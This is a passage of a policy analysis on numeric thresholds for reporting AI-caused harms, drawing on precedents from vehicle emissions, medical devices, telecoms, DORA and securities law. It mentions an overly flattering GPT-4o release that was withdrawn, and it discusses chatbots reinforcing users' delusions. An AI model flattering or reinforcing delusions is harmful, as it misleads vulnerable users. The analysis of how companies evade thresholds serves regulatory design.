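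The constitutional objection is about liability for differences between racial groups, so it doesn't apply to a threshold for harm to all patients. It could matter if an American rule required a company to report gaps by race and penalised the company based on the size of those gaps.

### Conformity factors for cars

European emission rules address a problem much closer to a gap between a metric and real outcomes. Carmakers used to design engines to pass a laboratory test, and many diesel cars that passed it emitted several times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx) on the road. The EU therefore added a road test using portable measuring equipment carried by the car. The *conformity factor* is the highest ratio the EU allows between a car's emissions on the road and the legal limit.

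The NOx limit is 80 milligrams per kilometre for diesel cars and 60 for petrol cars, according to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the road tests, gives the first conformity factor, the multiple of the limit allowed on the road, as 2.1 from September 2017. It was to fall to 1.5 from January 2020. A diesel car could emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road at first, and 120 after the change. The Commission later cut the 1.5 to 1.43.

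The factor is now 1.10 for NOx, or 88 milligrams for a diesel car, and 1.34 for the number of particles, according to ICCT (2022), a research group on clean transport. Under an EU regulation, the newest standard, Euro 7, has applied to new types of cars and vans since 29 November 2026 and will apply to almost all new cars and vans a year later. Euro 7 leaves the factors unchanged, according to the German motoring club ADAC (2025).

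These numbers combine two allowances. The part of the first factor above 1.5 was a temporary concession to give carmakers time to redesign their engines. The remaining 0.5 was a margin for error in the portable equipment. Researchers can measure that error, and the Commission has lowered the margin as the evidence improved. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility* describes a review of more than 550 tests, which found that the NOx margin could fall from 0.43 to 0.23. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) cites two reviews, from 2020 and 2021, as grounds for lowering the margins.

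Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the original factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court sided with them, ruling that the Commission had no power to loosen an emission limit that the EU's legislators had set. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment because the cities weren't directly affected and so had no right to sue. It didn't decide whether the factors were lawful. A drafter can avoid the same dispute by expressly giving the regulator power to set tolerances up to a stated limit.

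An AI reporting rule should keep the allowance for measurement error separate from the allowance that gives vendors time to adjust. Suppose an audit of the hospital records shows that they overstate missed visits by up to 0.3 percentage points, because some patients moved away and got care elsewhere. The authority could allow 0.3 points for that error and reduce the allowance as the records improve. If it also wanted to give vendors time to adjust, it could allow another point that expires after the first year. If it set a single tolerance of 1.3 points, nobody could tell later which part was still justified.

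The ratio is harder to apply to AI systems, because it requires a legal limit. The EU had set the limit of 80 milligrams before it introduced the road test, but nobody has set a permitted rate of missed visits, or of users who feel worse about their bodies. An AI rule will usually have to use a baseline instead, either from a holdout group or from the period before the system was installed.

### Trend reporting for medical devices

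Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation uses such a baseline, and already covers AI systems that count as medical devices. A manufacturer must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if the increase could significantly affect the balance of the device's benefits and risks. The incidents must also have led, or be able to lead, to risks that are unacceptable when weighed against the benefits. Harms too small to report individually can therefore become reportable together, which is not the case under the incident rules in the AI Act and SB 53.

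The regulation gives no figure for the size of the increase. The manufacturer compares the frequency or severity of incidents with what it described as foreseeable in its technical documentation. It must also set out its statistical method and observation period in advance, in its plan for monitoring the device after sale. The regulation covers products from plasters to pacemakers, so a single number would have made little sense. AI systems vary at least as much, so this part of the reasoning applies to them too.

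A similar rule could work for the scheduling model, although it isn't a medical device. Suppose the vendor documents a foreseeable rate of 5 per cent for missed visits and plans to test it every quarter at the 5 per cent significance level. With 2,500 patients a quarter, the vendor would expect 125 missed visits, and 147 or more would be a statistically significant increase. If the true rate rose to 7 per cent, the average would be 175, and the vendor would find a significant increase in about 99 quarters out of 100. It would then have to decide whether the increase was important enough to report.

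Specifying the method in advance stops the vendor from choosing a test after seeing the results, but the vendor can still choose a convenient baseline, such as a foreseeable rate of 7 per cent, or an observation period so short that few increases would be significant. A comparison with a past rate also can't show whether the model or a bad winter caused the rise.

For AI, the regulator should therefore approve the baseline, the observation period and the minimum important difference before the system goes into use. It should also require the vendor to justify the baseline with data from a holdout or from comparable clinics. Vendors of similar systems should have to use the same method unless they can explain why it doesn't suit theirs. The Commission proposed a wider revision of the device rules in December 2025, so anyone borrowing from Article 88 should check its current wording.

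## How long it must last and how many people it must affect

Besides a minimum size for the gap, a reporting rule needs to say how many people the gap must harm, and for how long, before a company has to report it. Setting those two figures separately gives odd results. Suppose the law requires a report when a gap harms more than 10,000 people for more than a month. A company would never have to report a gap that harms 9,000 people for ten years, a total of 90,000 person-years, but would have to report one that harms 10,001 people for five weeks, a total of less than 1,000 person-years.

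### Multiplying people by time

*Person-time* is the number of people a harm affects multiplied by how long it lasts for each of them. Ten people harmed for a year and 120 people harmed for a month both come to ten person-years.

Two invented cases show how much the choice of measure matters. An app with 50 million users changes its feed, and for one year 0.1% of them sleep slightly worse. A hospital group with 20,000 patients uses a scheduling model that leaves 5% of them without a treatment they need for three years. The authority considers a year without treatment 20 times as bad as a year of slightly worse sleep.

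| Test | Threshold | App | Hospital group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head count | 10,000 people | 50,000: report | 1,000: no report |
| Share of users | 1% | 0.1%: no report | 5%: report |
| Person-time | 10,000 person-years | 50,000: report | 3,000: no report |
| Person-time weighted by severity | 10,000 weighted person-years | 50,000: report | 60,000: report |

A drafter could lower any of these thresholds until both cases were reportable, but that wouldn't change which case looks worse. The app's gap is larger by head count and person-time, and the hospital group's is larger by share and weighted person-time. The weighted result holds only if a year without treatment is at least 17 times as bad as a year of poor sleep.

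Weighted person-time seems the best of the four, but it still favours small organisations. A practice with 1,000 patients that left 5% of them untreated for a year would have 1,000 weighted person-years, a tenth of the threshold. A rule that covers small organisations therefore needs an alternative trigger based on the share of people affected.

Person-time is also more practical than a head count because a company can calculate it from repeated surveys without knowing whether the same people are suffering each time. Suppose 50,000 of the app's users are sleeping badly at any time, but each recovers after a month and another user takes their place. Over the year the harm reaches 600,000 people instead of 50,000, but the total is still 50,000 person-years.

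The main drawback of person-time is that it counts three years of harm to one person the same as one year of harm to three people. This gives too little weight to the later years of an untreated disease that gets worse, and too much to the later years of an annoyance that people get used to. For harms that get worse, the authority could increase the weight with each year.

For about two decades, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has used person-time as a legal trigger for reporting outages. The FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004) requires telephone companies to report an outage if it lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 *user-minutes* (users multiplied by minutes). A 30-minute outage for 30,000 users just meets the threshold. A 10-minute outage for a million users has more than ten times as many user-minutes but is too short to report. In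 a town with 1,000 users, an outage has to last 15 hours to be reportable. Staff at the Kansas regulator wanted a threshold of 150,000 user-minutes to cover rural outages, which would have cut the 15 hours to two and a half, but the FCC refused.

Totals of person-time can mislead when one event dominates them. EU countries report major telecoms incidents to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which adds up the user-hours lost. The total rose from 841 million in 2020 to 5,106 million in 2021, and Security Affairs' *ENISA provides data related to major telecom security incidents in 2021* attributes the increase to a single EU-wide incident that three countries reported separately. Tracking only the hours or only the number of incidents can also mislead, because the two can move in opposite directions. In ENISA's *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025), incidents rose from 156 to 188 in a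 year while the user-hours lost fell significantly.

### How DORA combines its thresholds

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report "major" technology incidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major" using six criteria.

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients | More than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 (other limits cover transactions and business counterparties) |
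| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for services that support critical functions |
| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more member states |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses to the firm above €100,000 |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, or a likely breach of regulatory requirements or loss of important business |
| Data losses | Damage to data that affects the firm's business objectives or legal compliance, or malicious access that may lead to data losses |

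An incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets any two of the six thresholds. Malicious access that could lead to data losses is enough without a second threshold.

The 10% client threshold makes the rule proportionate for small firms, and the European Commission added the absolute threshold of 100,000 clients mainly for large ones. The two are equal for a firm with a million clients. A bank with 50 million clients has to count an incident once it affects 0.2% of them.

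Unlike person-time, the rule gives an incident no extra weight for exceeding a threshold by a wide margin. A 25-hour outage and a three-month outage both meet the duration test, but duration alone can't satisfy a second test. DORA covers technology failures, so it is only a precedent for gaps between a metric and an outcome, but the two invented cases show what would happen if a drafter copied it. Both gaps last longer than 24 hours, and neither reaches 10% of clients or 100,000 people. The app almost certainly has affected users in several member states, so it would meet a second test and its gap would be major. The hospital group operates in one country and would meet only the duration test, unless its patients complained or a newspaper reported the gap. The app's company would have to report despite causing the milder harm, because its affected users are in several countries, regardless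 of how many there are.

The economic test is also a poor fit because it measures the firm's losses, including any compensation it pays, while a company whose metric looks good when the real outcome is bad often profits from the gap.

Other parts of the regulation are more useful. Duration runs from when an incident begins, and if logs show that it began before anyone detected it, the earlier date counts. Under this rule, a gap that began three years ago but that a company discovers today would count as three years old. A firm that can't count the clients affected must estimate their number from comparable periods.

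DORA also has an aggregation rule, which the AI Act and SB 53 lack. Incidents that are too small to be major on their own count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the usual test. All but the smallest firms must check for such incidents every month. Without such a rule, an AI company could switch a harmful feature off just before a deadline and switch it on again later.

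The rule adds up incidents only within a single firm, so if a supplier's failure affects 200 banks, each bank assesses only its own clients. This would be a serious weakness for the scheduling model. If 300 clinics each had 200 extra missed visits, the total would be 60,000, but no clinic would reach a threshold of 10,000. This is another reason to make the vendor pool results from all its customers.

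### A year of reports under DORA

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. The European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, published the first official figures in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm. Almost 60% harmed fewer than 1,000 clients, if any. About 40% had no reported cost, and another 10% cost less than €1,000.

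The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that firms detected incidents early and contained them before they could do much damage. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents wholesale banks, argues instead in *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026) that the thresholds are only loosely related to an incident's actual impact. It wants regulators to drop the tests for downtime and cost and to raise the geographical threshold to three member states.

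AFME's members have an obvious interest in filing fewer reports, and the paper overstates the burden on an average firm by treating the 0.18 as a monthly figure when it is annual. But its complaint about geography is specific. Most AFME members had reported incidents in cross-border payment systems that had little or no effect on clients in either country. An earlier paper, AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025), objects to the duration test on similar grounds, because a large bank often takes more than 24 hours to fully resolve an incident. When large firms meet the geography and duration tests almost automatically, requiring two tests screens out very few of their incidents.

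The official figures can't show which explanation is right. Fewer than 1,000 clients may be more than 10% of a small firm's customers, in which case the incident was the kind the rule was meant to capture. The data also has errors. Some firms entered dates where the form asked for amounts of money, 15% left the cost field blank, and one firm inflated its sector's total by reading the criteria differently. And the figures cover only incidents that firms classified as major, so they don't show how many serious ones went unreported.

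Banks also object to the aggregation rule, and AFME wants regulators to abolish it because it brings in very minor incidents. One example it gives is the root cause "change management", which could cover a faulty control or one employee's mistake, so a firm might have to add up events that have little in common. The objection is hard to assess because the official report doesn't show how many reports firms filed because of this rule. An AI rule could reduce the problem by defining a shared cause narrowly, for example as the same model tuned on the same metric.

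Nearly every gap between a metric and an outcome lasts longer than 24 hours, and nearly every large platform operates in several countries. If these two tests were enough to trigger a report, large platforms would have to report nearly every gap, however few people it harmed. A gap should be reportable only if it also affects enough people or, better, enough weighted person-time. Geography should be used only to decide which authorities receive the report.

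A drafter can also set different thresholds for different readers. ENISA's *Technical Guideline on Incident Reporting under the EECC* (2021) describes a country with 5 million mobile users. Companies there tell the national authority about confidentiality breaches that affect more than 0.1% of users, or 5,000 people. The authority includes an incident in its annual EU summary if it affects 1%, or 50,000 people. A health authority could likewise receive reports of gaps at individual clinics and send only the largest to a national regulator.

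### When the harm never stops

Person-time keeps growing for as long as a harm continues. A standing condition has no clear end, so a company with one will eventually exceed any fixed threshold and stay above it. A rule therefore needs a set period for counting person-time, such as a year, and a way to decide when a continuing harm calls for a new report.

The best-known figures on such a condition are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated how many of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of three problems:

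- possible psychosis or mania: 0.07%
- explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent: 0.15%
- potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT: 0.15%

Secondary accounts sometimes merge these categories. Gomez and colleagues, for example, apply the 0.07% to psychosis, mania and suicidal ideation together, although OpenAI counts suicidal planning separately and finds it about twice as common. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts weekly users at roughly 800 million, which gives 560,000 people in the first category and 1.2 million in each of the others. Some people belong to more than one category, so the total could be between 1.2 million and about 3 million.

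OpenAI also reported that a model update had cut the rate of responses falling short of its standards by 65% for the first two categories and about 80% for the third. These figures measure the model's behaviour, which the company was training it to improve. OpenAI gave no earlier figure to compare with its estimate of how many users were in distress, so readers couldn't tell whether users were also doing better.

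Suppose a law requires quarterly measurements of a problem like these, and the rate starts at 0.15%. A *level* trigger requires a report whenever the rate is above a fixed figure. A *change* trigger requires one when the rate rises sharply from one quarter to the next. A *sustained-excess* trigger requires one when the rate stays above a baseline for a set time. The table shows the quarter in which each trigger would first require a report, for four invented three-year patterns.

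| Pattern | Level: above 0.10% | Level: above 0.25% | Change: up by more than 0.04 points in a quarter | Sustained excess: at least 0.03 points above 0.15% for three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.15% | 1, then every quarter | Never | Never | Never |
| Jumps to 0.30% in quarter 5, then returns to 0.15% | 1, then every quarter | 5 | 5 | Never |
| Rises to 0.20% in quarter 5 and stays there | 1, then every quarter | Never | 5 | 7 |
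| Rises by 0.01 points every quarter | 1, then every quarter | 11 | Never | 5 |

The lower level trigger produces 12 reports whatever the pattern. The higher one misses a permanent rise of a third and takes nearly three years to detect the gradual increase. The change trigger detects sudden rises fastest but never detects gradual ones. The sustained-excess trigger is slower and doesn't respond to the brief jump, but apart from the lower level trigger, it is the only one that leads to a report on both lasting rises. Together, the change and sustained-excess triggers cover every pattern except the first.

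The first pattern is the hardest, because a harm can be serious without getting worse. If 0.15% of 800 million users are in trouble every week and the rate never changes, neither trigger requires a report on those 1.2 million people. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows a category from epidemiology, calling a harm "endemic and unmitigated" when its rate has settled at a high level and nobody has managed to bring it down. The paper proposes persistence checks, which flag a harm that remains in a worrying phase over several assessments. In a reporting law, this could be an annual statement of the harm's level and the company's response, separate from the reports that a change triggers.

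Abraham and colleagues also divide the number of incidents by how much people use a system, since more use brings more incidents even if the risk stays the same. An authority needs both the number of incidents and the rate. If ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users to a billion and the rate stayed at 0.15%, 300,000 more people would be in trouble each week, but a trigger based on the rate wouldn't go off.

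Outsiders can't easily apply these triggers to public incident reports. In the researchers' data on self-driving cars, 57% of months had no incidents. Reports arrived an average of 170 days after the event, so a quarterly trigger would usually have missed the quarter in which the harm happened. The researchers concluded that statistical models were not enough by themselves and that a panel of experts should decide which phase a harm is in.

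### Baselines that move

A sustained-excess trigger works only if the baseline is fixed. Many monitoring systems instead compare each new figure with a recent average, to allow for changing conditions. Suppose the baseline in the last example is the average of the previous four quarters rather than a fixed 0.15%. If the rate rises by 0.01 points every quarter, the average rises too, and the excess never goes above 0.025 points. The trigger requires 0.03 points, so the company never reports. After three years the rate is 0.27%, and among 800 million users, 960,000 more people are in trouble every week than at the start.

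Changes in measurement can also move the baseline. OpenAI warns that its later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions and detection tools keep developing. Even a small change matters when the problem is rare. If a new detection tool wrongly flagged an extra 0.02% of users, the reported rate for psychosis and mania would rise from 0.07% to 0.09%, an apparent increase of 160,000 people. A stricter tool could hide a real increase of the same size.

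New users can also lower the rate of a harm without anyone recovering. If 0.15% of a service's 800 million users are in trouble, and 200 million people join, of whom 0.05% are in trouble, the overall rate falls to 0.13% even though 100,000 more people need help.

The simplest protection is for the regulator to fix the baseline and approve any change to it. When a company adopts a new detection tool, it could run the old and new tools on the same weeks of conversations, publish both results and adjust the baseline by the difference. It could also report long-standing users separately from new ones. A fixed baseline becomes outdated if, for example, a recession makes more people anxious regardless of which app they use. A comparison with a holdout group avoids that problem, except for harms that began before the group was set up.

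### Effects that fade and harms that come late

People often react to a change because it is new, and the reaction wears off. Suppose a redesign frustrates 8% of users in its first week, and the share halves every week after that. A second change frustrates 1% of users permanently. In the first week the redesign looks eight times as bad. Over a year it causes 16 person-weeks of frustration per 100 users, while the second change causes 52.

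A minimum duration prevents reports on short-lived effects. The right length depends on the harm, but a month would exclude most of the redesign's effect. The waiting period should not apply to severe harms. A company may release a dangerous update and withdraw it within days, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. A one-month minimum would exclude such an update however many people used it. Novelty can also hide a harm by making a bad change popular at first, as in the Facebook holdout with weaker quality filters. A company that stops measuring after the minimum period would not notice the later decline.

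Other harms outlast the system that caused them. Suppose the clinic removes its scheduling model after a year, but the patients who missed their visits wait another six months for new ones. Under DORA, downtime continues until a firm has fully provided any service that the outage delayed. By the same reasoning, the clinic's gap would have lasted 18 months.

Some harms appear only much later. If 1,000 patients miss a screening that would have found a treatable cancer in five of them, hospital records may show nothing unusual for years. A report that waited for the outcome would come too late to help those five people. But the clinic knows how many screenings it missed and can multiply that number by the known risk to estimate the harm. Existing rules already act on estimates. DORA's economic test includes costs that are "likely to exceed" €100,000, and the FCC counts everyone an outage could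 potentially affect, because a count of blocked calls would leave out people who never tried to phone. An AI rule could use expected harm wherever earlier research has established the risk, and later replace the estimate with the measured outcome.

### Lower thresholds for children and patients

The same gap can do more damage to some people than to others. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that reinforces delusions in someone who already has psychosis. They point out that existing severity scales don't adjust for who is harmed, although developers already predict users' ages and look for signs of mental illness. They propose making vulnerability a modifier, so that the same event scores higher when it affects a vulnerable person.

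A rule based on person-time could give more weight to harm to children. If a year of lost sleep counted three times as much for a child as for an adult, 4,000 children affected for a year would exceed a threshold of 10,000 weighted person-years, while 4,000 adults would not. The law could instead set a separate, lower threshold for children. This is easier to explain and prevents a company from offsetting harm to children with benefits to adults.

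The objection is that companies often don't know who is vulnerable. Suppose a platform has a million users, of whom 100,000 are children. Its age-prediction tool identifies 90% of the children but mistakes 5% of the adults for children, so it labels 90,000 children and 45,000 adults as children. If a harm affects 6% of children and 2% of adults, the measured rate in the labeled group is 4.7%, and the company would not have to report the harm under a 5% threshold for children. Companies with less accurate tools would be less likely to have to report, so the rule would give them a reason to keep those tools inaccurate.

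It is even harder to establish which users have a mental illness. OpenAI accepts some false alarms when it tries to detect these users because a stricter tool would miss too many real cases. A law that required companies to identify them would also push companies to collect health data that many people would rather keep private.

It often makes sense to attach the lower threshold to the service instead of the individual. For example, under the FCC's *Outage reporting requirements*, an American cable company must report a half-hour outage that potentially affects certain facilities for 911, the emergency number, or 988, the suicide and crisis line, even if the outage falls short of 900,000 user-minutes. The company doesn't have to find out who was trying to call. A lower threshold could similarly apply to every AI system that a hospital uses to schedule patients, and to every app designed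 for schools.

For general-purpose services, which children and people with mental illness use alongside everyone else, the regulator could require a survey that asks a random sample of users their age, and a test of the age-prediction tool on accounts whose owners' ages are known. The platform in the example could then use the test's error rates to correct its 4.7% to the true 6%, and would have to report.

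## Fixed numeric thresholds and how firms respond to them

A numeric threshold takes more work to write than a principles-based test but less to apply, as Kaplow argued about rules and standards in general. The regulator writes the threshold once, whereas companies, inspectors and courts have to interpret a principles-based test in each case. The extra drafting work is therefore worthwhile for events that are frequent and similar, but not for rare or varied ones.

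The number of cases at which a rule starts to save money is

*N* = extra cost of writing the rule / saving per case

In an invented example, a health authority spends an extra $2 million on studies to set a threshold for missed visits. Deciding whether a gap is reportable then costs a clinic $500, instead of the $5,000 it would cost to make a judgement and take legal advice. The threshold pays for itself after about 444 decisions, which would take about six weeks if a thousand clinics each decided once a quarter, but 37 years if the only users were three chatbot developers deciding equally often.

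Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can cheaply find out how it applies to what they plan to do. A clinic manager can compare a vendor's trial results with a 1-point threshold before buying the model, but few would pay a lawyer to predict what a reasonable patient would consider important.

Nobody knows how common metric-outcome gaps are, because many go unnoticed, but some kinds are probably frequent and similar enough for a numeric threshold. Missed medical appointments are one example, since thousands of clinics book appointments and hospitals record missed visits in much the same way everywhere. Emotional attachment to chatbots is a poor candidate for now, because there are few developers and they count different things. This is another reason to set a separate threshold for each type of harm.

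Similarity between events doesn't settle what the threshold should be. Data breaches are about as uniform as reportable events can be, yet American states differ on when a breach must be reported to a regulator. IRMI's *Breach Notification Laws* lists thresholds of more than 250 people in North Dakota, 500 or more in Florida and more than 1,000 in Alabama.

### Bunching below a threshold

When a threshold is public, firms can see how much they would have to change to stay below it. *Bunching* occurs when more firms or events fall just below a threshold than would if the threshold didn't exist.

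The best-studied case is a $75 million threshold in American audit rules. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires an outside auditor to attest to a company's internal financial controls. The SEC kept postponing this requirement for companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) below $75 million, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently.

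Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected floats from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. The estimate took three steps:

1. Count the companies in each $1 million band between $50 million and $150 million.
2. Fit a smooth curve to those counts, leaving out the bands from $66 million to $83 million, where companies may have adjusted their float.
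3. Use the curve to predict how many companies would have been in the omitted bands without a threshold, and compare that with the actual number.

For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million, where one observation is one company in one year. The actual count was 151 higher, an excess of about 13%. The previous ten years showed no detectable excess, so $75 million doesn't seem to be a size at which companies naturally settle.

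Almost all the bunching happened before 2010. Complying with the duty may have become cheaper after that, or companies may have found it harder to keep their float down. Dharmapala leans towards the first explanation, because other research suggests that companies can manage their float without prohibitive expense.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found bunching at $75 million and at two other regulatory thresholds, $25 million and $700 million. As a check, they looked at amounts with no legal significance and at years when the rules weren't in force, and found none. They then used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. In their model, a company just above the line shrinks its float because the adjustment is small, while a company far above it complies. If an adjustment of size *d* costs roughly *c* × *d*², and compliance costs *k*, companies will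 shrink from as far away as

*d* = √(*k* / *c*)

So if compliance becomes four times as expensive, companies will adjust from twice as far away.

They estimated that all the disclosure and governance rules together cost 4.1% of the median company's market value. Columbia Business School later put the figure at 4.3%, and at 1.2% to 1.8% for companies near certain thresholds. These estimates are hard to reconcile with Dharmapala's view that the burden is probably modest. The disagreement is largely about *c*, which nobody can observe directly. More direct evidence is limited. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that compliance cost non-exempt companies 19% more than exempt ones, but its sample of 96 can't be generalised.

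How the companies stayed below the line matters more to a drafter. Ewens and colleagues found that the companies paid out more to shareholders and replaced the money with debt. They were also more likely to release bad news in the second fiscal quarter, when the float is measured, but not in the third. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, had also concluded that some companies stayed small on purpose. By Dharmapala's account, their study found cuts in investment, which Ewens and colleagues did not find. The study by Ewens and colleagues is tighter because it compares companies just below the line with those just above it, in years with and without the rule. Dharmapala also describes a 2016 study by Gao in which companies facing higher compliance costs lowered their reported float by classifying more of their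 shares as held by insiders, without anyone selling a share.

Factories face a similar choice under the US Clean Air Act. A plant that could emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year is a "major source" and faces stricter standards, though the figure is lower in the most polluted areas. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) examined permits for 46,348 facilities and found substantial bunching below the threshold. In the paper's model, which strips out random variation, no plant would choose a level between 100 and about 124 tons. These results are preliminary. A reporting threshold would probably cause less bunching, because major sources face much more than a duty to report.

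Some of this bunching may reflect the cuts in pollution that the law is meant to produce, as when a plant installs a filter to get from 110 tons to 95. But the permits record what a plant *could* emit, given its design, pollution controls and any limits on its operating hours. A plant that never runs at night could lower its figure by accepting a ban on night-time operation, without emitting any less. Counting plants on each side of the line can't distinguish these two cases, so a regulator also needs data on actual emissions.

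### When the duty is only to report

Since 2010, American facilities that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year have had to publicly report their emissions. The rule doesn't require them to cut emissions, which makes it the closest of these precedents to an AI reporting rule. Yang, Muller and Liang compared power plants that had to report with plants that didn't, before and after the rule took effect. The reporting plants cut their emission rates by 7%. But companies that owned both kinds of plant appear to have moved production to the exempt ones. Emission rates at those plants rose by 25% to 56%, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021). Yang and colleagues found that the reduction disappeared when they measured whole companies.

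The 7% may overstate the improvement at reporting plants, because any production that owners shifted to exempt plants made the comparison group worse. Cheap natural gas may also explain the improvement, since gas prices fell sharply in those years and reporting plants were more likely to switch to cleaner fuels. Neither point explains away the rise in emissions at exempt plants whose owners also had reporting plants, so the evidence of shifting is stronger than the evidence of improvement.

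Under American health-data law, an organisation that loses the records of 500 or more people must notify the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) within 60 days of discovering the breach, while smaller breaches can wait for an annual report. HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* counts 663 larger breaches and 74,299 smaller ones in 2024. The department opened investigations into all of the larger breaches and two of the smaller ones.

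An organisation that has lost about 500 records therefore has a strong reason to count 499. Nobody appears to have published a bunching study of this threshold, so it is unclear how often that happens. Such a study would have to account for a spike that has another cause. *Still in the dark* (2024), an article on the news site DataBreaches, describes organisations that enter 500 or 501 as a placeholder while they are counting. Change Healthcare's entry stood at 500 for months before it rose to 100 million. In November 2024, 34 of the reports filed in 2023 still showed a placeholder. These organisations weren't dodging the threshold, since the placeholder put them in the stricter class, but some of their patients may never have received a letter. A rule that accepts early estimates should set a date for replacing them.

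### Gaming an AI threshold

A listed company has to borrow money or depress its own share price to stay under $75 million, while an AI company may only have to reword a survey question to stay under a threshold. Whether companies avoid a threshold depends on how hard it is to do so as well as how much they save, so avoidance could well be more common with an AI threshold.

The easiest way for a firm to stay below a threshold is to choose a convenient outcome measure. Suppose a scheduling model has raised missed visits by 1.2 points and the threshold is 1 point. The vendor has five defensible ways to measure the rise, each with a standard error of 0.5 points. Any one measure has about a 34 per cent chance of coming out below 1. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five does is 88 per cent. Measures of the same outcome tend to err together, so the vendor would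 gain less from having a choice than this suggests, but still enough to matter.

The remedy is *pre-registration*, in which the company files its measure, definitions and method of analysis with the regulator before the system goes live. The regulator has to review these plans, and companies may be stuck with a measure that proves poor. A pre-registered measure also can't detect a harm that nobody expected. The law should let companies add measures later but not drop the original one. The company should also file its denominator, since counting dormant accounts as users would lower the rate of harm, just as an influx of new users can.

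A company could avoid a fixed threshold by splitting one AI product into several, much as a power company can move production to an exempt plant. If the threshold is 10,000 weighted person-years and a company sells the same chatbot under four names, each causing 4,000 weighted person-years of harm, the company reports nothing even though the total is 16,000. An aggregation rule like DORA's would require a report if it applied to all of a company's products that use the same model and metric. An anti-splitting clause could go further and combine any products that the company separated mainly to avoid reporting.

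Aggregation rules and anti-splitting clauses both have drawbacks. Developers retrain models constantly, so they can argue about whether two versions are the same model. An anti-splitting clause depends on the company's motive, so applying it requires the judgement that the numeric threshold was meant to avoid. Aggregation can also hide a gap if the drafter applies it to rates. If harm rises by 6 points among 10,000 pupils who use a school version, and the company combines them with 990,000 unaffected adults, the overall rise is 0.06 points. The rule should add up people or person-time across products, but test rates for each product separately.

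Companies can also reset the baseline by calling each release a new product. A series of small rises could then add up without any release crossing the threshold, just as harm can build up across annual holdouts. The law can require a successor product to keep its predecessor's baseline. That rule fits poorly when a product really has changed, for example from a text chatbot for adults to a voice assistant for families, and the regulator would have to approve a new baseline.

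A fixed threshold also needs a rule for companies that cross it and later drop back. American regulators once had a policy known as "once in, always in", which kept a major source of hazardous air pollutants under the stricter standards even if its emissions later fell. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* points out that without this policy, a plant with good controls could run them less and let its emissions rise again, up to the threshold. But a plant that stays in the stricter class whatever it does has less reason to clean up. Politicians have changed the policy repeatedly. Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification* (2026) reports that since 2 January 2026 plants can again leave the stricter class, after Congress voided a 2024 rule. For AI, a limited version seems better, in which a company that crosses the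 threshold keeps reporting until it has stayed below it for, say, two years.

A company can use early stopping to stay below a reporting threshold in two ways. It can end a test before a slow harm appears, or it can watch the results and stop when they happen to look good. To illustrate the second, suppose the true rise is 1.5 points, the threshold is 1 point, and the final result of a one-year trial has a standard error of 0.35 points. The final result will fall below the threshold about 8 per cent of the time. If the company can check the running result every quarter and stop as soon as it is below 1 point, it will end up below the threshold about 32 per cent of the time.

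A fixed test length prevents this, but it may keep people exposed to a harmful feature after the harm has become obvious. The law could allow a company to stop early only if it also withdraws the feature. A company would then have to finish the test if it wanted to keep the feature, but would lose little if it wanted to protect its users.

Platforms could also time their behavior around the measurement, as companies did when they released bad news in the measuring quarter. A platform that knows its survey runs in the first week of June can show people a gentler feed that week. The regulator can still fix the date when data collection ends and the reporting clock starts, as long as the platform surveys a few users every day of the quarter. Daily surveys cost more and make it harder to tell which product change caused a rise.

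### Harm below the threshold

Every threshold leaves some harm unreported, and the unreported range is enormous when legislators write for catastrophes, as they largely did in SB 53. How much that matters depends on how much of the harm falls below the threshold. Of the health-data breaches counted for 2024, 99% (74,299) fell below a threshold of 500 people, but they affected only about 341,000 people, or about 0.14% of everyone affected. The larger breaches affected 243 million.

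Gaps at clinics could easily have the opposite pattern. Suppose 1,000 clinics have 10,000 patients each, and missed visits rise by 5 points at 10 of them and by 0.8 points at the other 990. Then 84,200 more people go without a visit, but a 1-point threshold would produce reports on only 5,000 of them, or about 6 per cent. Before setting a threshold, a regulator should survey a sample of organisations to find out which pattern applies.

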